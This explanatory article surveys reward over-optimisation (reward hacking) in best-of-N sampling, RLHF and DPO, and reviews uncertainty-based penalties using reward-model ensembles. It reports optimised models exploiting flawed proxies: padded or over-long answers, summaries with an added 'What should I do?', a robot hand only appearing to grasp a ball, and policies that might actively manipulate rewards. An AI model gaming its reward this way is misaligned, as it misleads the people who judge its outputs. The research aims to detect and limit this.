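# Reward over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling and RLHF, and the use of reward uncertainty to limit it

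## How a language model is optimised against a learned reward

Reward over-optimisation can occur when developers use a learned score to improve a language model's responses. A language model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses, some much better than others. To favour the better ones, developers train a second network, the reward model, on examples of human judgement to predict how good a response is. They use its score in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses and return the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the language model so that its responses tend to score highly.

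The score (the proxy reward) is an estimate of the quality that people want (the true reward), and for some responses it is much too high. A search for high scores finds those responses along with the good ones. If the search goes far enough, the true reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking. One proposed defence is pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes as lowering the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. A developer can apply it as a hard threshold, rejecting any response whose score is too uncertain, or as a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. Both versions need an uncertainty estimate that is large where the reward model's errors are large.

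### Training a reward model from comparisons

People find it hard to score an answer, and much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The training data for a reward model therefore usually consist of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public PRISM dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer.

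To get from such labels to a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label the person actually chose:

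loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss small. The network is normally a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, that number is a weighted sum of the features the language model computes for the text (4,096 features for LLaMA 7B).

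The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the loss, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. This doesn't matter when one reward model ranks responses to one prompt, but it matters when comparing scores from several reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

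There are several reasons why the score is only a proxy. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also much longer than the other and more cautious, and nobody can tell from the label which of these properties won the comparison. A reward model that had learned to favour length would fit this example perfectly well. The fit is also far from perfect in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes to compare summaries, and on comparisons held back from training the average accuracy ranged from 65.8% for the smallest size to 71.4% for the largest. (Some of the shortfall must come from inconsistent labels, which no reward model could predict.)

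Average accuracy is the wrong way to judge a reward model once a language model is optimised against it. Liu and colleagues split the true reward into the reward model's estimate and an error, and observe that the error may be small on average over the training comparisons but large for the response that maximises the estimate. Optimisation also changes which responses the reward model scores, because the optimised language model may produce responses that were rare in or absent from the reward model's training distribution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

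### Best-of-N sampling and how far it moves the model

Best-of-N sampling needs no training beyond that of the reward model. It draws N independent responses to a prompt from the reference policy (the language model before any optimisation against the reward), scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy. Raising N takes more computation per answer and never lowers the expected proxy reward, but it may lower the expected true reward.

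Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the reference policy. For each response sampled from the optimised distribution, they divide its probability under that distribution by its probability under the reference policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. For best-of-N, it has a simple formula that one can derive without knowing anything about the reward model.

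Give each possible response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's probability that lies on responses scoring no higher. If no two responses tie and no single response has appreciable probability, the rank of one random draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank below t only if all N draws do, which happens with probability t^N, so the rank of the winner has density N·u^(N−1), where the reference policy has density 1. The very best responses thus become N times as likely as before, and with N = 16 a response of median rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of that density:

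KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u]

For the winner, −log u exceeds a value s with probability e^(−Ns). That is an exponential distribution with mean 1/N, so E[log u] = −1/N and

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives about 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 8.4 for N = 12,500. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the result intuitively by comparing taking the best of N to taking the top 1/N of the distribution. The two are roughly alike, but the latter would give exactly log N nats, and the true figure is up to one nat less. Because the growth is logarithmic, the number of samples needed rises quickly with stronger optimisation, and reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per prompt.

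*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two possible responses, each with probability one half. Best-of-N returns the worse one only if all N draws produce it, so as N grows it almost always returns the better one. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overestimates the divergence because drawing the same response twice adds nothing to the search. The error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For a long free-form answer, δ may be tiny. If it is one in a billion, the formula is off by less than 0.002 nats even at N = 1,000. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?",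 Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose at around N = 20.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which equality holds: an infinite set of possible responses, a different reward for each, and a continuous, strictly increasing reward distribution. Real language models meet these conditions at best approximately, so a published curve that relies on the formula may overstate how far best-of-N is from the reference policy.

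### RLHF, PPO and GRPO

RLHF changes the language model's own weights. Its standard objective is to find a policy π (a distribution over responses to each prompt) that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy, the expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this expression has a known form:

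π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. A small β therefore magnifies errors in the reward. With β = 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by 0.5 becomes e^5, or about 148, times as likely as it should be relative to correctly scored responses.

Nobody can compute this optimum directly for a real language model, because the rescaling covers every possible response, so training approximates it by trial and error. The classic algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used to train models to write summaries. The language model writes a summary, and the reward model gives the whole summary one score. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from this score to get the reward. A separate network, called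 the value function or critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO then makes tokens (the pieces of text the model generates) more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. Gao and colleagues stress that this differs from the KL penalty. The limit on the ratio keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still take it far from where it started. The KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy.

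Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, drops the critic. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes it as an extension of PPO that keeps the limited updates and changes the calculation of advantages. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and the advantage of response i compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

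Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four responses receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and the update mostly makes the last response more likely, even if the reward model gave it a 6 by mistake. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05 produce the same four advantages, although they barely differ and the differences may be only noise. GRPO also puts the KL term directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, as *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains. Developers often use GRPO for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, but the same calculation works on scores from a reward model.

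The KL penalty limits over-optimisation to some extent, but it contains no information about where the reward model is wrong. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have the same proxy reward, the objective treats them identically, even if thousands of similar comparisons support one score and none support the other. Eisenstein and colleagues also object that the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference even when the improvement is certain, which is when a developer wants it to move.

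### Lack of data and disagreement between people

A defence that relies on uncertainty needs to be clear about which kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge, and better data or models can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing observed and, according to Dorka (2024) in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, cannot be reduced. For a reward model, aleatoric uncertainty comes mostly from inconsistent human labels. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that preferences differ between people, and that one person's preferences shift with mood and context. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulates the two kinds separately, reversing some of the training labels to create aleatoric uncertainty and testing on out-of-distribution responses, which are unlike anything in the training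 data, to create epistemic uncertainty.

The Bradley–Terry model outputs the probability that one response will be preferred to another, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the estimated difference in reward. If a thousand people compare two poems and split evenly, the next label is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the data give a precise estimate of the difference in reward, which is about zero. A reward model trained only on English summaries may well score one Hungarian proof 4 points above another, which corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred, even though it has no relevant data to support that estimate.

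*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, formally treats the reward as a fixed function of the prompt and response. Under this Bradley–Terry assumption, all the randomness is in the label, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic and can be expressed as an interval around the score. Lou and colleagues instead assume that the reward is random, and train a network to output both its mean and its spread. They accept that this randomness is hard to separate from epistemic uncertainty in practice, but argue that a high value of either is a reason to distrust a score, and so to discard or penalise it.

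Epistemic uncertainty seems more important for over-optimisation, because optimisation tends to push the language model towards responses that the training data do not cover. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty could steer the model away from any subject on which people differ, even where the reward model has plenty of data on how they differ, and leave it free to exploit unfamiliar responses. Disagreement also raises a problem that more data cannot settle. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. If they do not, someone has to decide whether the reward should represent the average person, a particular group or the individual user, as Liu and colleagues observe.

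An ordinary reward model outputs one number per response and provides neither estimate. Hahami and colleagues add that its training discards some of the information an estimate would need, because preferences held with 51% and 99% confidence become the same label. Anyone who wants to use reward uncertainty has to estimate it another way, most often by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores disagree.

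## Simulations of over-optimisation: true quality rises and then falls

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers trained several summarisers with PPO against the same reward model, each with a different KL penalty to vary the strength of optimisation. Human labellers then compared the models' summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

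The researchers also found specific mistakes in their reward models that an optimiser could exploit. They took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B) scored the altered summary higher than the original about two times in three, and the 6.7B model did so about one time in four.

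Human judgements are expensive, so a curve like this has few points, and producing one for each of dozens of reward models would cost too much. Most later studies have used a simulation instead of human judgements.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the score of a 6B "gold" reward model as the true reward. OpenAI had built this model for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a 1.2B language model against each proxy, with best-of-N and with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of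 1.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward, α describes the initial gain, and β describes how fast the gain erodes. (This β is not the coefficient on the KL penalty in the RLHF objective.) Each method has its own fitted α and β, so the values for one cannot be used for the other.

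Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β times that distance. The best-of-N curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve at e (about 2.7) times its own. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried two versions without this flaw, but one extrapolated worse and the other needed an extra parameter.

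With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or N of about 1,400. The average gold reward is 1.25 at the peak, compared with 0.99 at 16 samples and 1.16 at 60,000. In this example, going far past the peak wastes a lot of computation but loses little quality.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which grows only roughly in proportion to d.

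These curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look very different. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among the answers:

| N | Answer chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
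| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy found the right answer within ten samples and then abandoned it for a worse one with a higher score.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. As Gao and colleagues increased the number of parameters, both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of that number, and β fell. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α constant across all sizes and let only β vary. In this setting, a developer could therefore measure a few small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one.

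More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. With 2,000 comparisons, the average loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

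A 6B language model started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2B model and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same result. The summarisation researchers had already noticed this in 2020. At equal proxy reward, labellers judged PPO and best-of-N summaries to be about equally good, but PPO had moved further from the reference policy. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, so a KL divergence of 10 nats can mean quite different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When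 Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance from the starting policy, as stopping early would have done. At any given distance, the penalty gave a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they ran all their other experiments without the penalty. If the result holds more widely, a KL penalty can stop training from going past the peak in gold reward but can't raise that peak.

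### Noise and unfamiliar responses

A high score can be wrong in several ways. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The list follows a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and Gao and colleagues use it to interpret their curves.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error that averages zero. Responses with very high proxy rewards then tend to be both good and lucky. If both parts are normally distributed, and μ is the average true reward, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward p is

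μ + (p − μ) · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above average is on average 3 points better. The fraction is always positive, so more optimisation always raises the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the errors are confined to a narrow range. Noise of this kind explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but not why it would fall.

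Heavy-tailed errors are an exception. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. Over-optimisation is useless in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form, and long tails make the harmful outcome more likely. If enormous errors are more common than enormously good responses, an extreme score usually reflects an error. Even so, if the errors are symmetric, most often small and unrelated to quality, the true reward can only fall back towards its starting level. It can fall below that level only if the reward model prefers responses that are actually worse.

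Extremal Goodhart readily produces such preferences, because the relationship that the reward model learned may not hold for out-of-distribution responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, so selection favours longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one was better. Unlike independent noise, this error grows systematically as the search moves towards longer answers.

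Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, which they associate with β. Noise accounts for part of the gap between the proxy reward and the αd term. This reading fits the finding that β decreases as the reward model gets larger, since a larger network may generalise better to unfamiliar responses. But Gao and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar the winning responses were, so the attribution is an interpretation of the curves.

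*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. As in the formula above, each score is shrunk towards the average. But if every response has the same error variance, shrinking doesn't change the rankings, so best-of-N returns the same response. The correction helps only when some scores are less reliable than others. One would expect scores to be less reliable outside the training distribution, so the correction could help there if the uncertainty estimate can detect the errors.

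Causal Goodhart looks much like noise in these experiments. For example, informative answers may tend to be longer, so the reward model learns to favour length, and selecting for length then makes answers longer but no better. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models could not do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that can.

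### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

One might hope to avoid the problem by removing the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this by rearranging the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. If π is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), then r equals β · log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

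loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here β again sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Developers can train directly on comparisons, without sampling or reinforcement learning.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation still occurs with these algorithms. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on the Reddit summarisation data with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven values of β for each, and GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the KL constraint was loose, the best model often appeared a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1B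 models deteriorated almost at once, while IPO at 6.9B showed little or no deterioration.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the data don't support one of the two laws over the other. The win rates do follow a similar curve when people make the comparisons and the judge, GPT-4, has no part in labelling them. GPT-4 is still a model, with biases of its own.

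Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one person who prefers A to B and another who prefers B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, any new policy that also does so minimises the loss, whether A and B get 50% each or 1% each, with the other 98% going to a response C that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data. The data also leave a separate reward model's score for C undetermined, but in DPO an unwarranted preference for C changes the language model directly. Adding a penalty for long answers did not solve the problem either, and may have made it worse.

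True quality also rises and then falls when the reward is not learned from pairwise comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

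### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

If the trouble comes from responses the reward model has not seen, an obvious remedy is to label some of the optimised model's responses and retrain. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what this would do. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that α and β stay the same, and that distances add up. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

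R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Repetition therefore adds βd log k. Each further round adds less than the last, because log k grows more slowly as k increases. Repetition doesn't affect the losses from noise in α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with a 7B gold model, a 410M language model as the policy, and proxies of 70M and 160M. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and PPO optimised the policy against a newly trained proxy. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. Best-of-N could never reach that distance, because it would need around e^201 samples. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted from the reference each time, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence.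 The improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained.

Training each proxy on all the comparisons gathered so far worked best, perhaps partly because this provided up to four times as much data. But using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also prevented the collapse, so fresh data must help too. Averaging the scores of the proxies from successive rounds gave no clear advantage over using the newest proxy alone.

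Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the reference policy. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, a policy that had over-optimised rarely recovered, even with a better reward model. Its responses had become less varied, and the average gold reward did not get above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The diminishing returns that Gao and colleagues predicted therefore appeared in a different setting from the one they assumed. Their formula adds up the distances the policy moves in successive rounds, but the best procedure here returned the policy to its starting point each time.

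### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose that responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. Two separate limits then apply to the average gain over the reference policy. A policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. About all others the developer knows nothing, so the gain can't exceed what one would get by picking the best of those 2M. For normal variables that grows only as the square root of a logarithm. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the combined bound is

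gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound. They conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). With a hundred times as many comparisons, the budget would be about 4.6 nats larger.

By itself, this theory explains why gains stop but not why quality falls. Its proxy reward is the average true reward given the data, so any response without data gets the average score, and optimising the proxy harder leads to a plateau. Quality falls only if the reward model gives high scores to responses it has no data on, as real networks can.

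To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M explained almost the same share of the variation in this peak (99.2% and 99.0%), and both explained more than √M (80.3%) or M (57.1%). With the 1.7B and 4B proxies, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. The results were similar when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they reweighted the samples to imitate the ideal result of RLHF.

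The returns to data clearly diminish fast, but the exact formula is less certain. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. The search also stopped at N = 8,192, or about 8 nats, and the true peak for the best-trained proxies may lie at a larger N. They did not test human preferences or train a policy.

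### Errors that a gold model cannot reveal

In all the gold-model experiments, the gold score is correct by definition. In the riddle example, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48. A person would probably call the pothole a mistake, but it counts as the best answer in the simulation.

Real human labels contain such mistakes too. People sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would still reward the trick, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not help. Randomly changing some labels, as Aouad and colleagues did, does not simulate this problem, because random errors average out, unlike shared misjudgements.

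The simulation may also understate the fall in true quality, because Gao's proxies and gold model had the same GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy tends to make the same errors as the gold model, those errors don't register as over-optimisation. The researchers warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings.

An average score can hide worsening failures even when the measure of success is perfect. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on visual rewards, used the simulator's state to measure outcomes independently of the reward. Overall task success rose during optimisation while one kind of failure became more common, so checking only for a falling gold score would have missed the problem. Simulated tests of uncertainty penalties can also miss such failures when they rely on a gold model's average score.

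## How optimisation can be kept to rewards the model is confident about

If true quality falls because the search finds responses that the reward model overrates, one remedy is to keep the search away from responses whose scores may be badly wrong. A developer then has to choose how to estimate a score's uncertainty and how to use the estimate. These choices are mostly independent, since nearly any method of estimating uncertainty can be combined with nearly any way of using it.

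### Estimating the uncertainty of a score

The most common estimate of reward uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The models should roughly agree when the comparisons are enough to determine a score, but these differences can lead them to different scores when they aren't. They gave every model all the data because models trained on less of it performed worse.

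The usual measure of disagreement between reward models is the variance of their scores. Lou and colleagues instead use the largest difference between any two of their three models' scores. Neither measure can detect an error that all the models share, and shared errors are likely when the models start from the same pretrained network and are trained on the same data.

Five reward models also take about five times as much computation as one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation, in which ten scoring layers sit on top of one shared network and a single pass gives ten scores. The ten layers have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Sharing almost the whole model may have a drawback, since it leaves fewer ways for the scores to differ.

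Another approach is to train one network to output a distribution of rewards. Lou and colleagues' model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. It learns them from ratings of individual responses, which are scarcer than comparisons. Such a network most directly learns how much the labels vary for responses like those in its training data, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Any extra spread on out-of-distribution responses depends on how the network happens to generalise.

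Distance from the training data addresses unfamiliarity directly. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a network that reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward. Its uncertainty is

u = √(1 + c · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a list of features computed from the pair, c is a scaling factor, and Σ is a matrix that is small in the directions the training pairs cover well. A familiar pair gets a value near 1, and u grows as the features move away from the training set. Related methods use the features of the reward model's last layer, as in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), a Laplace approximation, the support of the training data, or the prediction error of a separate network, as in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

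A response's distance from the training data can show that it is unfamiliar even when every reward model in an ensemble scores it too highly. But an unfamiliar response may be excellent, and a reward model can be wrong about familiar ones. If the model learned from its training data to score padding highly, a padded answer will be close to that data, so its distance won't reveal the error.

### The decision rules

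Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r₁ to rₖ. Let m be their mean and v their variance, (1/k) · Σ(rᵢ − m)². The main rules are:

- Mean: score the response m.
- Uncertainty penalty: score it m − λv, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- Worst score: score it min(r₁, …, rₖ).
- Uncertainty threshold: score it m if v is at most τ, and reject it otherwise.

Averaging the reward models' scores serves as a baseline. It isn't pessimistic because, as Coste and colleagues point out, one model that greatly overrates a response can still raise the average. Another option, available only in training, is to leave the score unchanged and give uncertain responses less weight in the update.

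Most published methods use soft penalties, and hard thresholds on reward uncertainty are rare.

Four responses to one prompt, each scored by three reward models, show how the rules differ. A is sound. B is poor, but one model scores it far too high. C is better than A but unusual, so the models' scores for it differ. D is padded, and all three models score it too high.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Penalised score (λ = 0.5) | Worst score | Threshold (τ = 0.5) |
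|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 | 1.40 | 0.03 | 1.39 | 1.2 | kept |
| B | 5.5, 0.7, 0.1 | 2.10 | 5.84 | −0.82 | 0.1 | rejected |
| C | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.0 | rejected |
| D | 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 | 2.20 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 2.1 | kept |

Among A, B and C, the mean picks B, which is the mistake the defence is meant to prevent. The penalty picks C, the best of the three. The threshold and the worst-score rule both pick A, which avoids B but misses the better response, C. When D is added, all four rules pick it. The models agree about D, so comparing their scores gives no reason to distrust it.

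The penalty looks best here partly because of the settings chosen. It picks C for any λ between about 0.02 and 0.94, and A for any larger λ. A threshold between 0.67 and 5.84 would also accept C and reject B. No setting of either rule avoids D, except a threshold strict enough to reject everything.

### What the penalty assumes

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the penalty and the worst score from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of a response's possible rewards towards low values, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original distribution. The response is then worth

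−β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

When β is very large, the adversary can change very little and the formula gives the mean score. As β approaches zero, it gives the worst score. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it gives exactly m − v/(2β), which is the penalty with λ = 1/(2β). Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about the shape of the uncertainty and how wrong the scores might be.

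B's scores are far from normally distributed. With β = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the exact formula gives B a value of 0.76, while the penalty gives −0.82, which is lower than any of the three models' scores. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, since no distribution over the models' actual scores could produce such a value. It does no harm in the example, where B should be rejected, but a good response that one model scored unusually high would be undervalued in the same way.

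They nevertheless recommend the penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate anything more complex than a variance. Even the variance estimate is imprecise. With normally distributed scores from k models, its relative standard error is √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% with five models and 100% with three.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest tying the adversary's β to the coefficient of the KL penalty in RLHF, simply to have one less number to tune. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, λ would be 5, and the penalty would lead to A being chosen over C.

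The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. If all the scores in the table were twice as large, the penalty with λ = 0.5 would pick A instead of C, although each reward model's ranking would be unchanged. A value of λ that works for one ensemble may therefore be too large or too small for another.

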